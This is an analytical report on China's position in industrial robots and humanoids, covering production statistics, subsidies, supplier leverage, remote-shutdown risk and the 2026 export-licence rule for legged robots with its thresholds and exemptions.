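Robots already at work would also need replacement batteries. Nickel-based cells typically lose a fifth of their capacity after about 1,000 full charges. A humanoid that works 16 hours a day on a four-hour battery uses four charges a day and reaches that point in 250 days. It would keep working, but would have to recharge more often. LFP cells are heavier but can last several times as long, so a fleet that used them could run longer during an embargo.

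Ukraine's experience with drones is a weaker guide to humanoids. Its army can accept a drone that fails one time in ten because most drones make a single flight, but a hospital could not accept a humanoid with that failure rate. Quadcopters also don't use reducers or roller screws, so Ukraine's progress with motors is weak evidence of how fast a country could replace those parts.

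## Who assembles industrial robots and humanoids

A country that can't get reducers or magnets can still buy finished robots if someone will sell them. China is by far the largest market for factory robot arms, and Chinese companies ship most of the world's humanoids. But foreign companies supply almost half of the new robot arms in China's factories, and few humanoids anywhere do work that a customer depends on.

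### Industrial robots

The standard figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body that collects data from manufacturers and national associations. IFR (2025) counted 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, or 54 percent of world demand, and about 2.03 million in operation there. Many articles still quote those numbers, but IFR's newer *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that China installed 354,000 in 2025. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, gives the world total as 603,000.

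| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 (59% of the world total) | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

About 5 million industrial robots now work in factories worldwide, probably 2.3 million of them in China. The International Federation of Robotics assumes that every robot runs for exactly 12 years (Müller, 2025, *World Robotics 2025*), so China's stock at the end of 2025 is the 2.03 million robots of a year earlier, plus the 354,000 installed during 2025, minus the roughly 37,000 installed in 2013. Müller expects the cheap robots of recent years to last less than five years, so the true number may be lower.

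Another well-known statistic made China look more automated than it was. IFR had put China at 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023, against 295 in the United States. The blogger ameliakmichael argued in *China's Robot Density is Overstated* that IFR had counted too few Chinese workers and so overstated the density almost threefold. IFR has since lowered the figure to 166, which is close to the world average of 152 (IFR, 2026) and leaves room for many more robots in Chinese factories.

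Four companies have long led the industry: Fanuc and Yaskawa of Japan, ABB of Switzerland and Kuka of Germany. The Chinese appliance maker Midea took over Kuka in 2017, and ABB agreed in October 2025 to sell its robot division to SoftBank of Japan. All four also build robots in China, and the International Federation of Robotics counts robots that non-Chinese companies make there as "foreign", according to its 2021 release on China.

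Chinese brands sold 195,000 robots in China in 2025, or 55 percent of the market. Their share was 30 percent in 2020 and 57 percent in 2024, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*. Estun, a Nanjing company, sold more robot arms in China than any foreign maker in the first half of 2025.

Chinese companies are much less important abroad. They had 16.7 percent of world exports of industrial robots in 2024, up from 5.9 percent in 2020, according to *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Most industrial robots in the United States come from Japan and Germany.

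### Why China's own count is so much higher

China's National Bureau of Statistics counted 773,074 industrial robots made in the country in 2025, 170,000 more than the 603,000 that IFR counted as installed worldwide that year. Exports can't explain the gap, because IFR's count includes robots installed outside China.

Unsold stock can't explain much of the gap either, because the gap appears every year. Output in 2024 was 556,000 robots and sales were 302,000, according to Chinese figures in Yicai Global's *China's Industrial Robot Installations Rose 5% Last Year Amid Global Decline*. Over the two years, output exceeded domestic installations by about 670,000. Some of those robots went abroad, but if the rest were in warehouses, the makers would have had little reason to increase production again.

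The bureau probably counts more kinds of machine than IFR does. IFR includes only reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulators with at least three axes. It classes wheeled carriers that move goods around factories as service robots, and if a carrier has an arm on top, only the arm counts as an industrial robot. The bureau may include such carriers and simpler handling machines in China's official output, and it may count some robots twice if one company reports an arm and another reports the finished workstation.

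The sources also differ in which companies they cover. Müller notes that the Chinese robot association can give the IFR figures only for its own members, so some small makers may be missing. The National Bureau of Statistics' monthly releases, such as *Industrial Production Operation in December 2025*, cover industrial companies above a certain size, and this group changes as companies grow. Grant-Chapman and colleagues give the growth of output in 2025 as 28 percent, which implies about 604,000 robots in 2024 rather than the 556,000 first published, so the bureau seems to have revised its 2024 base.

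The federation's figures are better for estimating leverage because they count machines that do roughly the same job. The bureau's totals still show whether production is rising or falling.

### What the state paid for

The Chinese government made robotics one of ten priority technologies in Made in China 2025, its 2015 industrial plan. It followed this with a five-year plan for the robot industry in 2021 and a programme to spread robots into more sectors in 2023. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite a Reuters finding that the government set aside more than $20 billion for robotics around the start of 2025, as grants, loans, tax breaks and venture capital. A national fund announced in March 2025 is meant to direct $137 billion to AI and robotics start-ups over 20 years.

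Much of China's public funding for robotics comes from cities and provinces. Beijing and Guangzhou have each set up funds of 10 billion yuan, about $1.4 billion. Guangzhou began paying 20 percent of the price of locally made robots in 2014, and Beijing now has a programme for buyers of humanoids. State companies also buy robots. China Mobile, the telecoms operator, bought $17 million worth of humanoids in 2025 from suppliers including Unitree, in which it had invested.

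These policies coincided with the rise in the domestic share, but they also make the sales figures harder to trust. Grant-Chapman and colleagues warn that Chinese companies have a reason to exaggerate their purchases to collect subsidies, and start-ups have a reason to exaggerate their orders. They still treat the dominance of Chinese brands in newer markets as an early sign that these companies are out-innovating their rivals. Their examples are food and drink, where Chinese brands supplied 80 percent of robots in 2024, and textiles, where they reportedly supplied all of them.

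Popa reports that food and drink installations fell 37 percent in 2025, after rising 86 percent in 2024, and that textile installations fell 92 percent. The textile drop is so large that it looks more like the end of a few large projects, or of a subsidy, than a setback in a lasting market. Chinese carmakers, which had bought 69 percent of their robots from foreign brands in 2024, installed 38 percent more robots in 2025. Foreign suppliers' sales in China grew 27 percent that year, compared with 15 percent for Chinese brands.

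### How many humanoids there are

Estimates of humanoid sales in 2025 range from 7,000 to 18,000. The lowest comes from IFR, which counted humanoids for the first time that year. The others come from the research firms Omdia, Counterpoint and IDC.

| Estimate for 2025 | Humanoids worldwide | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | about 7,000 | robots taller than 140 cm, for professional use |
| Omdia | about 13,000 | shipments |
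| Counterpoint | about 16,000 | installations |
| IDC | about 18,000 | shipments |

The height limit probably accounts for much of the difference. It appears in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a reprint of an IFR release. Unitree's popular G1 and AgiBot's X2 are both about 1.3 metres tall. The IFR also bases its service-robot statistics on a sample of 238 suppliers and doesn't scale them up to the whole industry.

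Unitree, based in Hangzhou, became known for its robot dogs. AgiBot, founded in Shanghai in 2023, sells legged and wheeled humanoids. UBTech, an older company from Shenzhen, concentrates on full-size humanoids for factories. According to China Daily's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*, a 2026 market report placed all three in the first tier for product competitiveness, alongside Tesla and Figure AI. The two American companies are far behind the Chinese companies in volume.

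| Company | Humanoids shipped in 2025 | Plans and progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | about 5,170 (Omdia) | announced its 10,000th robot in March |
| Unitree | 4,200 (Omdia); over 5,500 (company) | 10,000 to 20,000 shipments planned |
| UBTech | about 1,000 (Omdia) | capacity for 5,000 a year planned |
| Tesla | about 150 (Omdia); nearly 800 (Counterpoint) | start of large-scale production planned |
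| Figure AI | about 150 (Omdia) | first production line designed for up to 12,000 a year |

Unitree or AgiBot may have been the largest maker, depending on which figure for Unitree is right. The two figures for Tesla probably differ because Tesla built Optimus robots for its own use and sold none, so its robots can appear in counts of installations but not shipments. Full-year results for 2026 aren't available yet, and companies' plans are a poor substitute. Tesla, for example, fell short of its plan to build about 5,000 robots in 2025.

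Chinese companies are commonly estimated to have made roughly 85 percent of the humanoids produced in 2025. The three largest had about 80 percent by Omdia's figures, so the estimate is plausible and may be slightly low. The share is measured in units, so a small robot for a university counts as much as a full-size one for a car plant.

Prices vary even more than sizes. Unitree launched its small R1 at $5,900 in 2025. The G1 started at about $16,000 and the full-size H1 at about $90,000. The cheapest G1 has no dexterous hands, and its owner can't reprogram it. A developer version can cost more than $40,000. Tesla has talked of eventually selling Optimus for $20,000 to $30,000, but it doesn't sell the robot now, and Figure AI doesn't publish a price.

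### What the humanoids do

Most humanoids don't yet do productive work. *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, as saying that carmakers run pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of robots per plant. She said many of the year's buyers were research institutions, or companies that wanted robots to generate data for AI models. Even the federation's low total therefore includes some research robots, which it had meant to exclude.

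According to Unitree's prospectus for a Shanghai stock listing, research and education accounted for about 74 percent of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, commercial and consumer buyers for 17 percent, and industry for 9 percent. Some commercial buyers rent the robots out for shop openings, weddings and trade fairs. Rents for a G1 reached around 10,000 yuan a day after Unitree robots danced on state television's Spring Festival gala in January 2025, then fell sharply as more owners offered them.

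UBTech sells more to industry and public bodies. Local governments have ordered its robots for centres where operators guide them through tasks to record training data. In November 2025 UBTech announced a 264-million-yuan contract in Guangxi, on the Vietnamese border, where the robots were to guide travellers and help with inspections and freight.

Nobody has published a reliable count of humanoids doing productive work. If Unitree's 9 percent applied to all 16,000 humanoids in Counterpoint's estimate, the number would be about 1,400. That figure may be too low because Unitree sells an unusually large share of its robots to laboratories, or too high because some robots bought by factories may only be on trial. The actual number is probably between several hundred and a few thousand.

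The humanoids already at work are still slow. A UBTech executive told the Financial Times in early 2026 that the company's Walker S2 was 30 to 50 percent as productive as a person, and only at tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality. Figure AI reported that its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina in about 1,250 hours of running, or about one part every 50 seconds. That was real production work, but a very small amount for a car plant. Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla wasn't yet using Optimus in its factories in any material way.

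A government that cut off the supply of humanoids today would mostly interrupt research. Stopping sales of factory arms would do more economic damage, but China is the smaller exporter of those.

### Designing close to suppliers

Assembly could still matter if it makes a country better at robotics over time. The simplest argument is that being close to parts suppliers speeds up design changes. An engineer in Shenzhen who finds that a robot's knee overheats can visit the motor maker in the morning and have a modified part within days. An engineer in California may wait weeks for the same part. If a design needs ten rounds of changes and each takes three weeks longer, the robot comes out about seven months later.

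Nearby suppliers also lower the cost. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that materials for a robot arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States. They credit many of these supply chains to foreign robot companies that set up factories in China.

Unitree's record fits the argument. It introduced the H1 in August 2023, the G1 in May 2024, the R1 in July 2025 and the H2 in October 2025. But Figure AI also introduced three humanoid generations between 2023 and October 2025, and it designs its own actuators and assembles its robots in California. An American company with enough money can apparently keep a similar pace by bringing the work in-house. Proximity may be most helpful to companies that can't afford to do that, which would explain why China has so many more of them.

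### Learning by volume

In many industries, the cost of making a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles:

cost of the latest unit = cost of an early unit × (1 − learning rate)^number of doublings

Suppose humanoids have a learning rate of 20 percent, meaning that the cost of making each robot falls 20 percent every time a company's cumulative output doubles. Output doubles five times between a company's 150th robot and its 4,800th, so the 4,800th costs 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, as much as the 150th. On these assumptions, Unitree and AgiBot would have a large cost advantage over Figure AI.

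Unitree's accounts partly support this. Its average humanoid price fell from about 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 168,000 yuan in the first nine months of 2025, while the company's gross margin rose from about 44 percent to almost 60 percent. Costs must have fallen even faster than prices. But much of the fall came from selling a smaller robot, the G1, which made up most of Unitree's later sales. In 2023 its only humanoid was the H1.

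The lead would also be easy to lose. Figure AI's first production line, if it ever runs at its full capacity of 12,000 robots a year, would make 4,800 in under five months. Part of the learning also happens at suppliers, which sell to foreign companies. If Leaderdrive makes a better reducer because AgiBot bought thousands, Tesla can buy the same reducer unless Beijing intervenes.

### Data from robots at work

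AgiBot's chief scientist, Luo Jianlan, argues in China Daily that "the more robots deployed, the more valuable real-world data is gathered." Grant-Chapman and colleagues agree, and conclude that Chinese companies already have a decisive lead in such data. A state-backed humanoid centre encourages companies to pool their recordings, so that a small maker can train on more data than its own robots produce.

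The sales figures don't support a lead that large. A robot that dances at a trade fair records almost nothing about how to pick up a screw, and a robot sold to a university may never send its recordings back to the maker. Data collection also doesn't require thousands of sales. AgiBot recorded more than a million task demonstrations with about 100 robots, then published them for anyone to use, including its American competitors.

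Data from paid work would be more useful than staged data, because it includes spills, jams and odd cases that nobody thinks to set up. The first company to put thousands of robots into real jobs may gain an advantage that others can't buy. No company had done that with humanoids by the end of 2025. The advantage will shrink if general-purpose AI models come to need much less robot data.

### Too many makers

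In November 2025 a spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, warned of a bubble in the humanoid industry. She said that China had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries, and that many of their products were very similar. By Omdia's count, all makers except AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech shipped a total of about 2,600 humanoids that year, which would average fewer than 20 each if divided among 150 companies.

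Competition has pushed prices very low. In October 2025 Noetix, a Beijing start-up, offered a child-sized humanoid for 9,998 yuan, or about $1,400. Grant-Chapman and colleagues describe thousands of Chinese robot companies competing on narrow margins. Unitree is profitable, but UBTech has lost money for years, and Estun lost about 800 million yuan in 2024 while gaining market share in factory arms.

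Suppliers may also be producing ahead of demand. China's output of robot reducers rose 73.3 percent in the first four months of 2026, while output of industrial robots rose 25.7 percent, according to official data reported by the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Humanoids use more reducers than factory arms, which may explain part of the difference. The rest could be stock for orders that haven't arrived.

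A bubble wouldn't necessarily weaken China's position. Chinese solar manufacturers also had too many factories and sold panels at ruinous prices. Many went bankrupt, but so did most of their foreign competitors, and China was left with more than 80 percent of world production. Something similar could happen with humanoids if foreign investors stop funding them before Chinese cities do. But solar manufacturers had a proven product to sell while they waited for rivals to fail, and most humanoid makers don't have one yet.

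### Refusing to sell new robots

China has little leverage over the supply of new industrial robot arms. An American or German factory that couldn't buy from China's Estun could buy from Fanuc, Yaskawa, ABB or Kuka, as most already do. Beijing could do more harm by withholding magnets from Japanese robot makers.

Foreign suppliers look stronger in China's car industry. If they kept their 69 percent share of the industry's robot purchases in 2025, Chinese carmakers bought about 54,000 foreign robots that year, or 4,500 a month. Suppose foreign suppliers stopped selling, Chinese brands needed nine months to qualify replacements for welding and painting, and the carmakers had a month's stock of robots. The formula used earlier then gives a loss of 4,500 × (9 − 1), or 36,000 robots.

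Such an embargo would be hard to carry out. Japan, Switzerland and Germany would all have to take part, and Kuka, which is Chinese-owned, would have to cut off China. The companies also build many of these robots in China, and Beijing could try to keep those factories running. It has intervened in a foreign-owned factory before, when it made a Japanese-owned battery plant in China stop supplying Skydio. To halt production, foreign governments would have to withhold the controllers and software that the factories import. The robot makers would also lose their largest market, probably permanently.

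China's share of about 85 percent in humanoids meets the first condition for leverage, which is concentrated supply. The other conditions are less fully met. An American laboratory that couldn't buy a G1 could order a more expensive robot, build one from an open design, or share the ones it has. The delay would annoy researchers but have very little effect on the wider economy. Beijing's leverage would grow if foreign factories and hospitals came to rely on Chinese humanoids before other countries could make enough of their own.

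### Controlling robots already installed

A supplier can also affect robots it sold years ago by withholding spare parts. Most robots need the maker's own parts, since another company's circuit board or joint won't fit. Suppose a country uses 10,000 imported humanoids, 2 percent of them break down each month and need such a part, and owners hold three months of spares. If deliveries stop, the spares run out after three months, and nine months later about 1,700 robots are out of use (10,000 × (1 − 0.98⁹)). Owners could reduce the loss by taking parts from broken robots.

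Withholding software updates works slowly too. The robot keeps running its old program, but it may not accept a new gripper, and nobody fixes its security flaws. If a robot has to contact the maker's server to check a licence or run its AI model, the maker can stop it at once. In the example, all 10,000 robots could stop on the same day, and spare parts wouldn't restart them.

Remote shutdown has happened with other machines. In 2022 a dealer for John Deere, the American tractor maker, remotely disabled farm machines that Russian troops had taken from Melitopol, Ukraine. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested an electric bus made by the Chinese company Yutong. It found that Yutong could reach the bus's battery and power systems over the mobile network, and concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus. Ruter found no sign that Yutong had ever tried, and noted that removing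 the SIM card would cut the connection.

Researchers have found comparable weaknesses in Chinese robots. In 2025 one group discovered an undocumented remote-access service in a Unitree robot dog, and another reported a wireless flaw that could let an attacker take over several of the company's robot dogs and humanoids. A third group found that Unitree's G1 humanoid regularly sent operating data to servers in China without telling its owner. Unitree shut down the remote-access service and later said it had fixed most of the other problems.

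Such flaws don't show that Beijing planned them. In 2017, researchers from the security company Trend Micro and the Politecnico di Milano took control of a factory arm made by the Swiss company ABB, and nobody concluded that Switzerland had planned the flaws that made this possible. Flaws that any skilled attacker can use also give the Chinese government no special leverage, whereas an update channel does, because only the maker controls it and China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work.

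Using that power would cost China heavily in exports. Once a Chinese maker had disabled robots on government orders, foreign customers would have strong reason to stop buying connected machines from China, including cars. Beijing would therefore be more likely to save the power for a war or a severe crisis, when it would care less about lost sales.

For now there are few machines abroad for it to act on. Some belong to Chinese companies, so disabling them would hurt China's own manufacturers. Robot installations in Brazil's car industry, for example, more than tripled in 2025, and IFR thinks the most likely cause was investment by Chinese carmakers. Factory arms can also usually work for years without an internet connection. A humanoid can do the same only if its AI model runs on a computer inside it, which a buyer can check before signing the contract.

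## China's export licences for legged robots

China would gain little today by refusing to sell humanoids, and its new export rule for legged robots mainly targets heavy robot dogs and leaves humanoids mostly unrestricted. The commerce ministry and the customs administration published the rule on 30 November 2026 as Announcement No. 63, *商务部 海关总署公告2026年第63号* (2026). From 29 December, exporters need a licence for some legged robots, for certain joints designed for them, and for a long list of software and technology for legged robots of every kind.

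### Which robots need a licence

The announcement defines a legged robot as a mobile robot that uses one or more legs to move. A robot that walks on feet needs a licence if it reaches any threshold in the middle column below. Robots with wheels at the ends of their legs have higher movement thresholds, presumably because rolling is faster and uses less energy than walking.

| Property | Walking robot | Wheel-legged robot |
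|---|---|---|
| Total weight at rated load, with battery | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Weight without battery | 65 kg | 65 kg |
| Works stably in heat | at 55°C or above | at 55°C or above |
| Works stably in cold | at −30°C or below | at −30°C or below |
| Communications | radio or satellite | radio or satellite |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Maximum range | 15 km | 25 km |
| Longest jump | 60 cm | 100 cm |
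| Highest climb | 30 cm | 80 cm |

English accounts usually give the first threshold as 80 kilograms including the battery (e.g. Stan, 2026, *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*), but the Chinese text specifies the weight "under rated load". If this includes the load, a robot dog that weighs 60 kilograms and is rated to carry 20 would reach the threshold.

The communications threshold is also ambiguous. The Chinese word, 电台, usually means a radio set of the kind that soldiers and ships use. If it included Wi-Fi, nearly every robot dog would need a licence and the other thresholds would have little purpose. Gao Junyao, a robotics researcher at the Beijing Institute of Technology, supports the narrower reading. He told China National Radio that the rule does not control robot dogs of ordinary performance (*部分腿式机器人为何启动出口管制？*, 2026).

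### The exemption for two-legged robots

A note below the thresholds exempts robots with one or two legs, unless they can join together to form a machine that needs a licence. Without that condition, an exporter could ship a robot dog as two halves for the buyer to bolt together. The note also closes the opposite loophole by covering larger robots that come apart into machines needing a licence.

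Many headlines omitted the exemption. Slashdot's *China Curbs Some Humanoid Robot Exports Over Security Concerns* (2026), which repeats a Bloomberg report, lists humanoids among the robots China is restricting. TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) is correct about the exemption. UBTech, which sells full-size humanoids, announced on 1 December that it understood the rule to have no direct effect on its business.

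Unitree's R1, a small humanoid that launched at $5,900, is exempt from the licence requirement because it has two legs. A humanoid weighing 100 kilograms and running at 25 kilometres an hour would be exempt for the same reason. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026), which relied on CNBC and Ars Technica for the details, points out that the R1 weighs less than 30 kilograms, far below the weight limit, but the R1's exemption doesn't depend on its weight.

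It is less clear how the rules apply to the R1's software. The announcement separately requires a licence for operating systems designed for legged robots, including two-legged ones, and every R1 leaves China with such software installed. It doesn't explain how customs should treat software inside an exempt robot. Requiring a licence for that software would make the exemption pointless, so the ministry probably means only software exported separately. A laboratory that orders Unitree's simulation tools with an R1 can be less sure that its whole order is exempt.

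### A heavy robot dog

Unitree's B2 is a robot dog for inspecting power stations and carrying equipment over rough ground. Unitree says it weighs about 60 kilograms with its battery and can walk with a load of more than 40 kilograms. The company also says it can travel more than 20 kilometres unloaded, jump 1.6 metres and run at 6 metres a second.

6 m/s × 3.6 = 21.6 km/h

The B2 therefore exceeds the limits for speed, range and jumping, and probably for weight as well, since the robot and its load together come to 100 kilograms. Exceeding any one of these limits is enough to require a licence. Unitree could sell a slower version abroad, but to avoid the requirement it would also have to shorten the robot's range and jump, which are among the reasons to buy a B2. According to *机器人出口管制将实施，宇树等相关概念股走弱* (Lü, 2026), Morgan Stanley also expects the B2 and the newer A2 to reach some of the thresholds.

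Small robot dogs for homes and classrooms are mostly well below the limits for weight and range. Their makers will still have to measure less familiar things, such as jump height, because a robot that can do a backflip can probably reach the 60-centimetre limit.

### A knee for an American humanoid

The announcement also controls some actuators, which it calls "integrated joints". A joint needs a licence only if it is specially designed for a robot that also needs one, and its maximum torque exceeds both 200 newton-metres and 100 newton-metres per kilogram of the joint's weight.

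torque density = maximum torque ÷ weight

| Joint | Maximum torque | Weight | Torque density | Designed for a controlled robot? | Licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest rotary actuator that Tesla showed for Optimus in 2022 | 180 N·m | 2.26 kg | 80 N·m/kg | No | No |
| Knee of Unitree's H1 humanoid | 360 N·m | about 1.9 kg | 189 N·m/kg | No | No |
| Invented example: a hip joint for a heavy robot dog | 250 N·m | 2 kg | 125 N·m/kg | Yes | Yes |

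Tesla's Optimus has linear actuators in its knees. The strongest actuator Tesla showed in 2022 weighed 2.2 kilograms and pushed with a force of 8,000 newtons. On a 5-centimetre lever, it would produce 400 newton-metres of torque at the knee, or about 180 per kilogram of actuator. Both figures exceed the rule's thresholds, if the rule applies to linear actuators at all. But the actuator still doesn't need a licence, because the supplier designed it for a two-legged robot.

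Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Ars Technica called the joint rule the biggest warning sign for American companies, and that wider controls on components could set Optimus back. Beijing could widen the rule, but as it stands, a Chinese supplier can send Tesla a purpose-built knee of any strength, as well as the reducers, screws and motors to build one, none of which the announcement lists. The magnets still require licences under the April 2025 controls.

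Joints that suit both robot dogs and humanoids are riskier to buy. Unitree lists the same maximum joint torque, 360 newton-metres, for its B2 robot dog and its H1 humanoid. If a supplier sold one joint model to makers of both, officials would have to decide which kind of robot it was designed for, which could delay an American customer's order. The customer could avoid this by ordering a joint of its own design, but a custom joint is harder to replace if the supplier stops selling it.

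### Drawings, training systems and AI models

The rules on software and technology matter more to humanoid makers because they have no exemption for two-legged robots. The software list covers:

- robot operating systems
- simulation systems
- platforms that coordinate robots with local computers and the cloud
- systems for collecting data and training models

The technology list has ten entries, including robot arm design, dexterous hands, flexible joints, sensors, navigation, task decisions and coordination of groups of robots. Both lists cover only items specially designed for legged robots, so a general-purpose simulator or a hand designed for a fixed factory arm should be outside the rule. The only research exemption is for motion-control technology used in basic research.

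Under this rule, a Chinese company needs no licence to ship a finished humanoid hand to California, but may need one to send the drawings. The same could apply to the Chinese suppliers that plan to make Tesla's robot parts in Thailand. They can export the machines and components for a factory there, but the know-how for a flexible joint or a hand is on the list. If the ministry refused to license its export, the Thai factories could do little more than assemble parts from China.

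The licensing rules also affect joint research. Yi (2026) notes in *出口管制来了，宇树们的海外生意还好做吗？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, that Unitree, AgiBot and LimX have been expanding abroad through developer platforms, software licences and joint development. An engineer in Shenzhen who sends a foreign partner a new training system may now be exporting a dual-use item, one with both civilian and military uses.

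The ministry had already proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. If the final list included a model that controls robots, a Chinese company might need a licence to install it in a robot in Germany, but not to let the same robot get instructions from the model on a server in China. Buyers would have reason to dislike depending on the server, because the maker could stop the robot by switching the server off.

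The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, which would protect much of what Chinese robot companies have published. The text of Announcement No. 63 has no such exemption. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the 23 technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### Pressure without refusals

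The ministry has promised to approve every application that meets its requirements, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). It can still pressure buyers without refusing any licences.

The ministry can delay exports of legged robots. According to Yi's summary of a guide that Beijing's city authorities published on 2 December, it has 45 working days to process an application, the same as for magnets, not counting time spent on some special reviews. The direct cost of the delay is small. Yi reports that the main industrial robot dogs of Deep Robotics, a Hangzhou company, sold for an average of 287,500 yuan in 2025, or about $40,000. If the company borrowed that much at 5 percent a year, nine weeks of interest would add about 2,500 yuan per robot, less than 1 percent of the price. But an electricity company that needs its robots by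 a fixed date can't plan around an approval that may come in three weeks or twenty. The ministry could also process applications faster for some countries than for others, as it can with magnets.

As with magnets, licence applications also identify the final users. Over time, the ministry would learn which foreign police forces, fire services and power companies depend on Chinese robot dogs, and how many each has bought. Beijing could use these records if it wanted to cut off a particular user.

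If a robot falls just short of a threshold, its exporter must state its specifications and declare that it doesn't need a licence. Customs officers who doubt the declaration can challenge it and hold the goods until they are satisfied. The announcement sets no time limit for a challenge and doesn't define how close to a threshold a robot must be to need a declaration. A robot dog that runs at 19 kilometres an hour surely needs one, but one that runs at 15 might not. Customs prepared for this kind of checking in April by adding fields for control codes and related details to its export forms, according to a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's trade office, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (April 2026).

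Listing the robots as dual-use items also brings them under existing bans. In January 2026 China prohibited all dual-use exports to Japanese military users, and to anyone else whose use of them would strengthen Japan's forces, as the law firm Han Kun explains in *中国出口管制的常态化演进* (2026). A similar ban covers the American military. From 29 December, both bans will apply to a B2, as will the ministry's blacklist of foreign organisations that may not receive dual-use items. The ministry added 14 organisations from the European Union to that list in July, according to the Shenzhen bulletin of August 2026.

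The ministry could widen the rule with small edits. If it deleted the note on two-legged robots, heavy or fast humanoids would need licences. If it removed the condition that a joint be designed for a controlled robot, a strong humanoid knee would need one too. Foreign companies know this, so some may look for a second supplier before anything changes. The ministry can also make exporting easier. *両用（デュアル・ユース）品目の輸出包括許可について* (2026), by the Japanese trade agency JETRO, describes the general licences that Chinese rules have provided for since December 2024. Beijing could let exporters use these for friendly countries and require a separate application for each export to other countries.

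The announcement gives Beijing a legal way to withhold spare parts and updates for robots already abroad. A replacement hip for a B2 probably needs a licence, as does a new version of its operating system. A new version of the H1's operating system might need one too, even though the H1 was exempt when it left the factory.

All this gives Beijing more control over robot dogs than over humanoids. According to the research firm Counterpoint, which Yi cites, nearly 35,000 four-legged robots shipped in the first half of 2026, and Chinese companies supplied more than 90 percent of them. About 40 percent, or 14,000, went to industrial and other professional users. However, most customers could cope with a delay. A power company that can't get a robot dog can send a person around the substation with a thermal camera, as it did before.

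### Why Beijing acted

The ministry says that armies can use these robots for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that controlling their export protects China's national security and helps it meet its non-proliferation obligations. Gao adds that robot dogs can carry guns or explosives, and that large groups of cheap ones could mount more complex attacks.

Armies are already experimenting with such uses. Chinese soldiers showed robot dogs with rifles on their backs during an exercise with Cambodia in 2024, and larger "robot wolves" took part in Beijing's military parade in September 2025. According to *China tech war expands to humanoid robots* (2026), an Australian ABC report, new footage of a robot from the state arms maker Norinco appeared a few days after the announcement. The robot seems to crawl under barbed wire and drop a mock explosive charge, with robot wolves alongside. The report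 also includes a video that El Salvador's president shared of an armed robot dog firing during a raid in Haiti. The report doesn't identify the robot's maker, but Beijing is unlikely to want Chinese companies' robots used in similar raids.

Modern Robotics & A.I. cites another explanation, Ars Technica's suggestion that the rule "may be a response" to recent American measures. Dao Insights' *US blocks new foreign-made humanoid robots* reports that the United States stopped approving new models of foreign-made humanoids and robot dogs in July, and that China's commerce ministry promised to protect Chinese companies. In late October, President Trump declared imports of factory robots a threat to national security. About two weeks before China announced the rule, the United States also moved to restrict China's remote access to advanced AI chips.

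The timing of the licences is consistent with retaliation for the July ban, but their contents are less so. They exempt humanoids and concentrate on robot dogs, whose new models Washington had already shut out. To hurt American robot makers, Beijing could have listed humanoid joints, reducers or roller screws. It had also already responded to the ban by August, with a series of countermeasures that Han Kun mentions in *准入式贸易管控* (2026). The thresholds for extreme temperatures, radio links and rough ground seem to describe a military robot more than an American import.

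The military explanation is weaker for the software and technology lists. Bomb disposal may need a dexterous hand, but a system for training two-legged warehouse robots has no obvious military use. The more likely motive for these lists is to keep know-how in China. Gao cites China's leading position and mass production as part of the reason to act now. Beijing has taken similar steps in other industries, with controls on battery cathode technology in 2025 and, according to National Business Daily's coverage of the robot rule (2026), on tunnel-boring machines in October 2026.

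A rule written for security reasons can still be useful in a trade dispute. The ministry gave advance notice to governments with which it holds regular export-control talks and offered to discuss the policy with them. If a country wants faster licences, China could ask for trade concessions in return.

### The cost to Chinese exporters

Unitree's shares fell 8 percent on 1 December as investors reacted to the announcement, although the whole Chinese market was weak that day. Their worry is understandable, because the company earned 732 million yuan abroad in 2025, almost 44 percent of its main revenue.

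Export licences would probably affect only a small part of Unitree's revenue. The company now earns more from humanoids than from robot dogs, and more than 70 percent of the robot dogs it shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or teaching. Morgan Stanley estimates that industrial robot dogs will bring in about 10 percent of Unitree's revenue this year. If Unitree exports the same share of these as of its other products, licences would affect about 4 percent of its revenue.

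Unitree's smaller rivals have more at stake. Zhiyuan Kutuo (智元酷拓), which is AgiBot's robot dog business, and Deep Robotics led the industrial market in the first half of 2026, while Unitree ranked fourth. Nearly 70 percent of Zhiyuan Kutuo's shipments went to industrial customers and 40 percent went abroad. If the industrial share was the same at home and abroad, about 28 percent of its shipments could need a licence. Deep Robotics increased its foreign revenue about sixfold in 2025, and more than half its total revenue came from 681 robots of its industrial X series. Neither company has published a list of affected models, so these figures show only where the burden is likely to fall.

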